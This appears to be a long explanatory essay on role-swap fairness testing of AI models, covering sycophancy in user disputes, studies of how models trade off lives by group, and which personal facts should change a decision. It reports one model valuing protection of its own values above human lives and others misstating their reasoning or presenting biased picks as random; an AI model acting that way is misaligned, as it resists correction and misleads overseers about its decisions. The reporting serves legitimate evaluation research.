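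| User | First account | Omar lent, Greta borrowed | Greta lent, Omar borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Lender's | 86% | 92% |
| Lender | Borrower's | 78% | 84% |
| Borrower | Lender's | 56% | 62% |
| Borrower | Borrower's | 48% | 54% |

Averaged over the other two factors, making the lender the user adds 30 points, putting the lender's account first adds 8, and giving Greta the lender's place adds 6. A tester who had only Omar's telling and Greta's telling would compare 86% with 48% and might blame the whole 38 points on favouritism towards the user, although 8 of them come from the order. (A later section deals with order effects when a model ranks many options.)

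*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests each of 60 disputes with the user on each side and in both orders, for a total of 240 prompts. Swapping the names as well would double that to 480.

A smaller experiment suggests that the party whose perspective a model takes can affect its judgment much more than the order of the answers. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, had models rate who was to blame in everyday dilemmas, from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others). They kept the text the same but told the model to imagine being either the narrator or the narrator's opponent. GPT-4o's average rating was 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 3.83 and 2.28. Reversing the order of the two possible answers moved the averages by only 0.13 and 0.34, respectively.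 The gaps of about 1.5 points between roles probably exaggerate what happens when a party is the user, because telling a model to imagine being a party encourages it to take sides.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest legal test of how the parties' identities affect a model's judgments. It changed one attribute at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions. It left out cases where the law makes the attribute relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The 16 models tested showed more bias over demographic attributes than over other facts. But the models set prison terms for defendants and did not decide between two parties, so this test has the same gap as most name-swap audits.

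### Is the teller's account evidence?

One could argue that the chatbot was right to give Omar and Greta different answers, because the first time it had only Omar's word, and he never mentioned the second pump. *BASIL* (2025) raises this objection to sycophancy tests in general, because a changed prompt may contain new evidence that could make a different answer rational.

One result from Cheng and colleagues supports the objection. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. If sycophancy toward the user were the main cause of the double verdicts, the models should have stopped clearing both sides. But the share of pairs in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%. Llama-3-8B's share fell from 68% to 64%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The tone changed more. For example, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o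 offered emotional validation to both sides fell from 69% to 29%. The slant of each story therefore seems to cause most of the double verdicts, while the user's presence mainly affects how sympathetic the answer sounds.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reach a similar conclusion about factual questions. They added a false claim to questions that four recent models had answered correctly. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking approval.

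In a quarrel, though, the teller has something to gain. Suppose 95% of people who are in the right tell a story that makes them look right, and so do 85% of people who are in the wrong. A judge who starts with a 50% belief that the teller is in the right should move only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%, after hearing such a story. A specific, checkable fact, such as the pump in the van, deserves more weight than the general slant. A chatbot that goes from 50% to near certainty on Omar's slant alone is treating him as a neutral witness. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, whereas in a quarrel the neutral party's claim should carry more weight.

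Making models more stubborn is a poor remedy. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and suggestions from a credible source 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so a model could look impartial between Omar and Greta because it ignores useful information from both.

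Courts deal with one-sided stories by hearing both parties before deciding, a duty that Suttle and Lillis treat as basic to a fair hearing. A tester can do the same by giving the chatbot both accounts each time and changing only the line that says which party is the user. Both versions then contain the same facts about the pump, so new evidence can't explain a change in the verdict. (A later section discusses whether the chatbot owes its user some loyalty.) *SWAY* (2026) applies the same principle to opinions by changing only the user's stance. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) uses bets with a known answer. In one, the user says that Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest, a friend says the opposite, and the model has to name the winner. If the model flatters the user, the friend wrongly loses the bet.

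Suttle and Lillis also ran a test that kept the facts and the argument the same. Each model first decided a case without hearing from either party, then received an argument for the side it had decided against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 11% of trials when the argument was presented with the case, but in 55% when the conversation included its first decision and the argument came as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 at its medium reasoning setting reversed slightly less often when the argument came as the user's reply (11%) than when it was presented with the case (17%).

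## Do models value some people's lives above others?

When researchers force language models to choose whose lives to save, many favour some nationalities, religions and races. The researchers express this as an exchange rate, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model's ranking of the groups is fairly repeatable, but its exchange rates aren't. A model with an extreme rate can also treat the same groups almost equally when given a practical task. In Germany, a driverless car that can't avoid hitting somebody may not choose the victim by age, sex or any other personal feature, but that rule doesn't cover language models.

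### A rule against weighing lives

In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry published a recommended code for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the code prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act turned part of the code into law for cars that need no human driver. Their accident-avoidance systems must put human life above everything else. If lives are at risk whichever way the car goes, the system may not weigh them by personal features.

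In effect, the law requires role-swap invariance, and the legislature has decided to treat age as a trait of the person rather than part of the role. Suppose a car can't stop in time, a child is 10 metres ahead in the left lane and a pensioner is 20 metres ahead in the right lane. The car may steer right because it will have slowed down more by the time it reaches the pensioner, but then it must also steer right when the child and the pensioner change places.

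Many people would want a driverless car to favor some lives over others. The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, covering about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also tended to spare people of higher social status. A car that always spared the young would hit the pensioner in either lane, which is a gap of 100 points on a role-swap test.

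The respondents were volunteers judging cartoon scenes, so the survey is only a rough guide to what people would accept on a real road. Their views on age still conflict with the law, and it isn't obvious that the law is right. (The next section covers whether doctors may consider age when rationing treatment.) But hardly anyone would defend a rescue service that took nationality or religion into account, which is why the results for language models attracted so much attention.

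### How to calculate an exchange rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a model's choices between outcomes to infer how many lives of one group it treats as equal to one life of another. They gave the model two outcomes, such as 600 people from one country saved from terminal illness and 500 people from another, and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also reversed the order of the options, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome as a percentage.

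They then looked for utilities that would explain the percentages. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5 and the means differ by 1, the model chooses the better outcome in 84% of answers. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the choices.

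For each group, Mazeika and colleagues next fitted a curve through the mean utilities of saving different numbers of people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The slope *a* measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. Since ln 1 = 0, *b* is the utility of saving one person from the group. The analysis excludes groups that the curve fitted poorly.

The exchange rate comes from setting two of these curves equal. If groups *X* and *Y* have the same slope, then *M* lives from *Y* are worth *N* lives from *X* when *a* ln *M* + *b*(*Y*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*(*X*), which gives

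*M*/*N* = *e*^((*b*(*X*) − *b*(*Y*))/*a*).

With *a* = 1 and a difference of 3 in *b*, the rate is *e*³, or about 20 lives to one.

Dividing by *a* has an odd consequence. A difference of only 0.3 in *b* also gives 20 to one if *a* is 0.1. In that case, the model doesn't strongly favour either group. It barely responds to numbers, so it takes a great many extra lives to offset a slight lean. A role swap tells the two cases apart. Take two groups of 1,000 and 100 people, treat "the group of 1,000" as the role, and keep the variances at 0.5:

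| Slope *a* | Difference in *b* | Exchange rate | Model saves the 1,000 if they are the favoured group | Model saves the 1,000 if they are the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 100% | 24% | 76 points |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 to 1 | 70% | 47% | 23 points |

The two models have different serious faults. The second model saves the smaller group of 100 in 30% of answers even when the larger group is also the one it favours, and an exchange rate alone doesn't show this.

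If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. For example, if two groups have the same *b* but slopes of 1 and 0.8, one life from the first group equals one from the second, but 1,000 lives from the first equal about 5,600 from the second.

### What the models chose

By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States. On one reading of the published chart, a Nigerian life counted for about 20 American ones. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

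An independent rerun in October 2025 applied a similar method to newer models and to race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one Black life as much as eight white lives, and one South Asian life as much as 18. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 12 and 17. GPT-5 valued all the non-white groups almost equally, with one life from any of them worth 20 white lives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 were similar. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. The other models generally valued women's lives above men's, by a factor of about 1.5 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than 4 in GPT-5 Mini.

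In the strangest result, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in that comparison, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans, and ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two phrases refer to largely the same people, so the method can't have measured how the model values their lives. It more likely picked up the tone of the texts in which each phrase usually appears. This weakens the claim that models have a settled view of what a life is worth. The result is still a problem for anyone whose case file a model might read, because the decision could depend on which phrase a clerk had typed.

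### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and rephrased the request, and the resulting utilities stayed highly correlated. But a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes mainly shows that their overall order is stable. The ratio between two particular groups could still change substantially, because it depends exponentially on a small difference in utility.

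One critic reran the experiment with the published code and a single change, which was to spell out what each choice would cost. Where the original option had 600 Christians saved, the new one had 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dying. GPT-4o's rates shrank sharply:

| Comparison | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | about 12 | 2.0 |
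| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the new wording removed 70 to 80% of the difference on the logarithmic scale of *b*.

The critic's explanation is that the original question asks which news is better, not whom to save. News that somebody in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good. The same news from the United States also means that somebody there caught malaria, which is rare and a little alarming. A person who values both lives equally might therefore prefer the news from Nigeria.

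The study's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, and that stating both consequences describes different states, so he would expect the utilities to change. He added that terminal illness, unlike malaria, is common everywhere, and that adding "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the rates. The point about malaria is fair. But the rest of the reply concedes that the questions did not compare the consequences of a choice, which is the comparison that matters most for an agent. A dispatcher with one crew is choosing between two consequences rather than two news reports, so the rates of 1.4 to 2.0 are more relevant. These rates still differ from 1, although nobody has shown that the remaining difference would persist under other reasonable wordings.

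A second objection is that the models had no way to decline. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 of the same countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it ranked the countries unequally, much as before. When they added a midpoint for "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Neutral answers are common in other preference tests too. Across the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026), between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences were neutral when the format allowed it.

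Khan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the forced format may have created the bias. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter every time, whichever option it labels. Averaging over both orders then gives an even split, and so equal utilities. Indifference therefore doesn't explain a consistent lean towards Japan. The lean may come from a weak association that decides the answer only when nothing else can. Whether that association does any harm depends on whether the model has a neutral option in a real tie, such as tossing a coin or asking a supervisor, or must name a household.

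Letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to one, according to the first author, who compared the quick answers to a person's snap judgements. Most agents now reason before they act, so this is probably the most reassuring finding in the debate, but it is also the one with the fewest published details.

### The same choice inside a task

Reasoning doesn't make the answers stable, however. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models reason at some length before choosing, and varied only the task in which the choice came up. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task at all. The choices covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and events such as nuclear war.

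The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio was lowest for Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.69, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68. The rate between human lives and money shifted by a factor of 1.89.

The 2.47 covers all kinds of outcomes and isn't the same quantity as a rate of lives for lives. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by the other's, with "no change" fixed at zero. Suppose saving one person from each of two groups has utilities of 6 and 3, and a new task raises the 6 to 7. Their rate rises from 2 to 2.33. Under the logarithmic formula with a slope of 1, the number of lives in the second group that balance one life in the first rises from 20 to 55. In this respect, the median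 understates how unstable the rates between groups could be. But some of the 2.47 is chance, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. The average shift between two tasks was smaller, at 1.55.

In their example of this instability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. A developer who had tested only the bare question would have found nothing wrong.

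### Trust in a country is not the value of a life

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, which went online in 2026 and builds on the exchange-rate method, covers the most recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models choose between two prominent people, two companies or two countries. For countries, they are asked which one they trust more to be a force for good and whose growing influence they would welcome more. For companies and people, they are also asked whom they would work for and support. The results don't give updated exchange rates between human lives, because none of these questions ask models to trade off lives.

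None of these questions involves anyone dying. Someone can trust the Swiss government more than the Russian one and still value a Russian child's life as much as a Swiss child's. The question closest to measuring the value of a life is "Who do you care about more?", which the Center for AI Safety asks only about named people. A model might prefer a doctor to a dictator because of what each has done.

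Readers can also misread the scores. The dashboard reports them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the model picks the higher-ranked name in about 91% of pairings. These odds are not an exchange rate between lives. The questions don't include numbers of people, so the results can't provide a curve like *U*(*N*) or show how many citizens of one country the model would treat as equal to one citizen of another.

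### From preferences to behaviour

One would expect a model to work harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted each model's utilities for saving people of different nationalities and religions, for saving animals and for political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary contest. The sponsor promised that if the model's entry won, it would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

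| What Zhou and Ackerman changed in the instructions | How often the judges preferred the entry with the change |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and widening the gap between the two outcomes made no difference. The other rows show that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate models the way desires motivate animals, so odd preferences are not necessarily a safety concern.

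The conclusion is sound for effort but is little evidence about how models choose between people. Models wrote no better when promised that 1,000 lives would be saved than when promised nothing, so the experiment could hardly detect whether it matters who those people are. A dispatcher only has to pick one address over another, which doesn't require being motivated by the newborn in the cold house. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their stated preferences, while their task performance mostly did not.

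In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. This is further reason for caution, because a reader who believed the written reasoning would not have known that a preference had changed the answer.

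Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is closer to a choice between two households. A user who can't decide between two leisure activities asks the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even with access to a clock they could have used to randomise the choice, and mostly presented the pick as random. This weakens the earlier suggestion that a coin toss makes a tie safe, unless a separate program tosses the coin. In an exploratory test, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which fits poorly with the null result for writing.

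Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 were tested both in the forced choices and in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. In the forced choices, all three had exchange rates of roughly 12 to 20 white lives for one Black life. In the audit, they also favoured Black names, but by no more than about one percentage point. The hiring gaps were in the same direction as the exchange rates, but their size could not have been predicted from those rates. Grok 4.1 Fast, whose predecessor had treated races about equally in the forced choices, had a slightly larger hiring gap than Gemini.

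The hiring audit may understate what would happen in an emergency, since a model could call back both candidates and had only a name to go on. None of these studies had a model act where rescuing one group meant losing somebody from another. The most defensible prediction is a modest lean in the direction of the exchange rates that matters mainly when the two claims are close. To see why, suppose that in the choice formula an agent's lean towards one nationality is worth 0.3 units of utility and the variances are still 0.5. If two calls are equally urgent, the agent helps a given house 62% of the time when the favoured family lives there and 38% when the other family does, a gap of 24 points. If that house is more urgent by 2 units, the figures are 99% and 96%. A tester who tried only clear-cut emergencies would see a gap of 3 points and could easily mistake it for noise.

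## Which facts about a person may rightly change the decision?

A role-swap test needs a list of facts that are allowed to change the decision, and that list has to come from outside the test. Anyone who dislikes a result can claim that the fact that made the difference was part of the role. Almost everybody would put need on the list, but people disagree about age, consent, old promises and especially blame. When two patients need the same kidney, most people give it to the one who didn't damage their own health, while most language models leave the choice to chance.

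A *relevant difference* is a fact about a party that may properly change the decision. An agent makes an *improper difference* if it decides differently when only irrelevant facts have changed, and a *missed difference* if it decides the same way when a relevant fact has changed. Swapping names can uncover only improper differences, so it would never catch an agent that tosses a coin to choose between a newborn and a healthy adult in equally cold houses. A tester has to change a relevant fact, keep the names the same and check that the decision changes.

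### How to excuse any failure

In the storm example, the agent sent the crew to the cold house in 90% of runs when Greta lived there and in 70% when Omar did. How bad this gap looks depends on which facts the tester counts as part of the role.

| What belongs to the role | What the swap moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The cold, the newborn and the flood | The names | 20 points |
| The cold, the newborn, the flood and the householder's name | Nothing | None |
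| The street address | Each household, with its newborn or its flood | 80 points |

In the second row, the roles are "Greta's cold house" and "Omar's flooded house" before the exchange, and "Omar's cold house" and "Greta's flooded house" after it. Invariance requires *h*(*r*, *a*) = *h*(*r*, *b*) for every role *r*, but no role occurs under both assignments, so there is nothing to compare and every agent passes. In the third row, Greta takes her newborn and her broken heating to Omar's address, and the crew goes to her there in 90% of runs. The crew left her old address waiting in 10% of runs before the exchange and in 90% after it, so the agent fails the test badly even though it was right to follow the newborn.

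Hare's thesis that moral judgements are universalizable has the same weakness. In *Moral Argument*, Bennett (1960) set out the objection that a "universal principle" could be that anything exactly like one fully described case is wrong. A person can honestly accept that principle without being committed to any judgement about other cases. Bennett amended the thesis so that the principle may mention only some of the facts, but he saw that this hardly helps, because a description can leave out a few details and still fit no other case that will ever arise.

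*Hare's Error* explains that Hare couldn't ban principles just for being detailed, because he distinguished universality from generality. "Never kill people" is more general than a version with exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution, but both are equally universal because neither names an individual. Requiring universality rules out "because she is Greta", but it doesn't clearly rule out "because the householder is called Greta", since other people could have that name. Lemasters reports Don Locke's example of a man who says he should rule because people named Nimrod Q. Poindexter ought to rule.

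Hare would ask Poindexter to imagine the roles reversed, so that his rival has the name and he doesn't. If he won't accept his rival's rule in that case, he has to drop the principle. Locke replied that logic requires only that Poindexter give some reason, and that rejecting his name as morally irrelevant brings a moral judgement into a supposedly logical argument. Lemasters thinks Locke misunderstood the aim, because Hare asked people to be consistent and never promised that they would agree. That is a fair defence of Hare, but it doesn't help a tester, who needs an agreed list of the facts that count. It is at least very safe to judge that names don't.

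Bennett's own answer is more useful because it describes a procedure. Suppose a dispatcher says the crew should go to Greta because her house is cold. A critic points out that Omar's house was just as cold last week and nobody went. The dispatcher adds that Greta has a newborn, and the critic replies that Omar had one too. The dispatcher can always avoid losing the argument by adding another fact, but has to state each one openly, and eventually the only one left may be Omar's ethnicity. Many people would then withdraw the judgement, either because they don't believe ethnicity matters or because people would stop listening if they admitted that they do.

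An AI agent can supply another plausible fact whenever somebody asks, so the people who deploy it must be held accountable for which facts count. If a utility publishes its list of relevant facts before the test and the test then shows a gap, the utility can still add "the householder's name" to the list, but it has to do so publicly, where its customers can see the change.

### Need and expected benefit

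Need is how badly off somebody will be without help, and expected benefit is how much the help is likely to improve things. Suppose Greta's house is at 4°C, and a crew has a one-in-four chance of bringing it up to 19°C. Omar's house is at 9°C, and the crew is certain to bring it up to 19°C. Greta's need is greater, but the expected gain is 10 degrees at Omar's house and only 3.75 at hers.

The case for following benefit is that a crew sent to Greta leaves both houses cold three times out of four. The case for following need is that the people who are hardest to help, often poor people with old boilers or sick people with several illnesses, would otherwise always come last. Medical ethics hasn't settled the matter either, since according to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, the standard frameworks for rationing care recommend maximizing benefit, treating people equally and giving priority to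 the worst off, and these can conflict. Both facts clearly belong to the role, because the temperature and the state of the boiler stay with the house.

Age is a harder case because it is a trait of the person that can also affect how much they benefit. Suppose patients aged 30 and 70 need the same kidney. One argument for the younger patient is that a transplant will probably give them more years. Another, the "fair innings" argument, is that the older patient has already had 40 years that the younger one may never get. If the transplant would give each patient ten more years, only the second argument would still favour the younger. Opponents reply that a 70-year-old has as much claim to the rest of their life as anyone else, and that a rule based on age treats a whole class of people as worth less.

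A middle position lets doctors use age only as evidence of how well the treatment will work, so a fit 70-year-old can be treated before a sick 30-year-old. This position is easier to defend than either extreme. A tester can check whether an agent follows it by giving both patients the same prognosis in the file and exchanging their ages, which should not change the agent's decision.

Some models have followed much cruder rules than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several models, all since superseded. In one experiment, each choice was between two patients, each of whom was 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, but they could prefer the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.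 Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages.

A rule that always favors the younger patient is lexicographic. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A model that follows this rule passes any test that swaps the patients' names, but it ignores every difference in health between patients of different ages.

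### Vulnerability and unequal stakes

Vulnerability is how much worse the same misfortune would be for one party than for another. Suppose Greta, who is 30 and healthy, and Omar, who has heart failure, live in separate houses that are both at 10°C. Sending the crew to Omar seems right, because the cold is more dangerous for him. The main objection is that, in practice, an agent may infer vulnerability from a person's group and put a fit 80-year-old ahead of a 30-year-old whose asthma isn't on file. An agent that counts only specific, recorded facts avoids most of this, although people who are good at describing their troubles will still have an advantage.

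Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a voting rule that combines the preferences of everyone with a stake in its output. They doubt that such a system should satisfy anonymity, May's requirement that exchanging ballots leaves the result unchanged, because it may affect some people far more than others, and those people may deserve more weight. They add that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody.

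This is a good objection to a rule that counts only the ballot. A role-swap test can avoid it by making the stakes part of the role, so that whoever has heart failure gets the greater weight. But this works only if the tester lets the condition move from one person to the other. Suppose the lifts break down in both Greta's building and Omar's, and Greta uses a wheelchair. If the tester treats her disability as part of her identity, it stays with her when she and Omar swap places. A good agent will then repair the lift in whichever building she lives in, and the test will show a gap of 100 points.

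Children and other dependents raise a similar question. If one of two kidney patients has two small children, choosing the other patient also harms the children. But giving parents priority seems to treat childless people's lives as worth less. One solution is to list the children as separate parties, so that their loss counts without raising the value of their parent's life. The parent may still get the kidney, and some people will object to that whatever the reasoning.

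In Dickerson and colleagues' study, human participants favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with the participants in those cases, but not when the patients' age and drinking also differed. A tester who varies one fact at a time can therefore miss a disagreement about how much weight that fact should get relative to others.

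### Responsibility for the danger

Suppose Greta's heating failed because she ignored three reminders to have her boiler serviced, while Omar's failed because a tree fell on the power line. Their houses are equally cold, and the crew can reach only one. Should Greta wait because she caused the danger herself?

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, from August 2026, tested 12 models on the medical version of this question, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. One patient had no unhealthy habits, and the other's drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet might have contributed to their kidney disease. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the second patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 from people in an earlier study.

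In a separate set of cases about who should get the only kidney, the answers differed. The second patient had since given up the habit.

| Who chose | Gave the kidney to the patient without the habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

About 68% of people chose the patient without the habit, 3.2% chose the patient with it, and 29.2% left it to chance. If a coin flip decided the cases left to chance, the patient without the habit would get the kidney about 82% of the time. Most models nearly always left it to chance, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it chose the patient with the habit about 20% of the time.

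The models' random choices were at least partly about fairness, not just a way to avoid the question. On a seven-point scale of unfairness, the models gave deciding by the patient's habit an average of 5.6, while people gave it 3.9, which is almost exactly neutral. When models rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, most of their written reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Written reasoning isn't always reliable, as the giraffe estimates in the previous section showed, but here it fits the ratings.

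People who believe that desert matters will call this a missed difference. Since somebody has to go without the kidney, they think it should be the person who took the risk rather than the one who avoided it. People who believe that care should follow need will call the same choice proper equality. They argue that hospitals should treat illness, not punish its causes, and that addiction and upbringing leave some patients with much less choice than others. By their standard, the improper difference is in the human answers. We can't use the 67.6% figure to decide between these views, because it is only the share of people in one study, mostly from Western, educated populations, who held one of them.

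Swapping names can't show whether a person's responsibility should affect the decision, because an agent can pass whether or not it considers responsibility. A tester can at best report how much responsibility changes the decision and let whoever is accountable for the agent judge whether that is too much or too little.

A judgement about responsibility is also easy to mistake for one about benefit, since a patient who damaged one kidney by drinking might damage the next. The study removed this difference in benefit by making the medical effects equal. In a version about hip replacements, smoking hadn't caused the disease but would complicate the recovery, and the models chose the non-smoker in 23% of cases, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer. The rise came from a few models and wasn't statistically significant. But one of them, Claude Haiku without extended reasoning,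 went from choosing at random every time to choosing the non-smoker 85% of the time, which suggests that it counted smoking as a medical risk but not as a fault.

That distinction may help explain why Dickerson and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. When they added a coin toss to the options, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. The 2026 study attributes the contrast to its own cases, in which the patients were identical except for a habit that made no medical difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the earlier pairs also differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models favoured the lighter drinker. But unless the case rules it out, a model can take heavy drinking as a sign that the kidney won't last. The later study also used newer models, which may be less likely to judge patients by their habits.

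The older models also gave weight to blame unrelated to the disease. In cases where people disagreed, people would trade off dependent children or drinking against the number of serious crimes a patient had committed, but many models wouldn't. Responsibility for the danger can't justify counting these crimes this way, since a crime such as fraud doesn't cause kidney disease.

Developers can change which facts affect a model's decisions. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on further choices by the same people. After training, Qwen-3-14B predicted 77% of these correctly, up from 58%. The trained models also learned to toss a coin, as people sometimes did, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

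### Consent

A person's consent to a risk may rightly change the decision, but only to the extent that it was informed and voluntary and covered this particular harm. Suppose a utility has to cut the power to one of two houses for a night. Omar chose a cheaper tariff that allows a few such cuts each winter, and Greta pays the full price. It seems fair to cut Omar's power, because he accepted the risk in return for a lower price. That reason is weaker if he took the tariff because he couldn't afford the other one, or if he didn't understand that a cut could come on the coldest night of the year. And if he has a newborn, his consent doesn't cover the harm to the child.

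The kidney study tested the first of these conditions by varying what the patient had known about the health risk. People's answers barely changed, but the models assigned much less responsibility and fault to a patient who hadn't known about the risk and couldn't easily have found out. In that case, models without extended reasoning chose the other patient 12.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% when the patient had known. Wrong advice that the habit was safe had about the same effect as no information, whether it came from a person or an AI.

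If people are answerable only for risks they chose with good information, then it was mainly the human participants who missed a difference here. But good health information doesn't reach everyone equally. A model that excuses the uninformed will therefore be more lenient towards patients from some communities than others, and an audit by group might record that leniency as bias.

A tester also has to decide whether consent moves with the person in a swap. If the tariff belongs to the house, the cut should stay at the same address. If Omar keeps his tariff when he moves, the cut should follow him.

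### Promises and earlier claims

At noon, the utility promises Omar the next free crew. At one o'clock, Greta calls from an equally cold house. Most people would say the crew should go to Omar, who may have turned down a neighbour's spare room because of the promise. Many would change their minds if Greta had a newborn. Another objection is that a queue favours whoever got through on the phone first, which may depend on little more than whose phone was charged.

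Role-swap tests handle promises well, and *Richard Hare*, an introduction to Hare's philosophy, uses a broken promise to illustrate universality. The promise stays with the role, so after the swap Greta is the one who called first and the crew should go to her.

Reasons such as "my commitments" or "my children" count only for the person whose commitments or children they are. *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) argues that if such reasons can justify an action, then the conclusion that the action is right must also hold only relative to that person. This difficulty matters little for the dispatcher, because the same utility made the promise in both versions. It matters more when an agent owes special duties to its user, which the next section discusses.

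An earlier loss can also give someone a claim. Suppose the two houses are equally cold, but Omar has already had two power cuts this month. One view is that the past is irrelevant, because it doesn't make his house any colder tonight. The other is that the same household shouldn't keep losing. Bachmann and colleagues describe a line of research on "temporal fairness", which tries to balance people's interests over a series of decisions instead of within each one.

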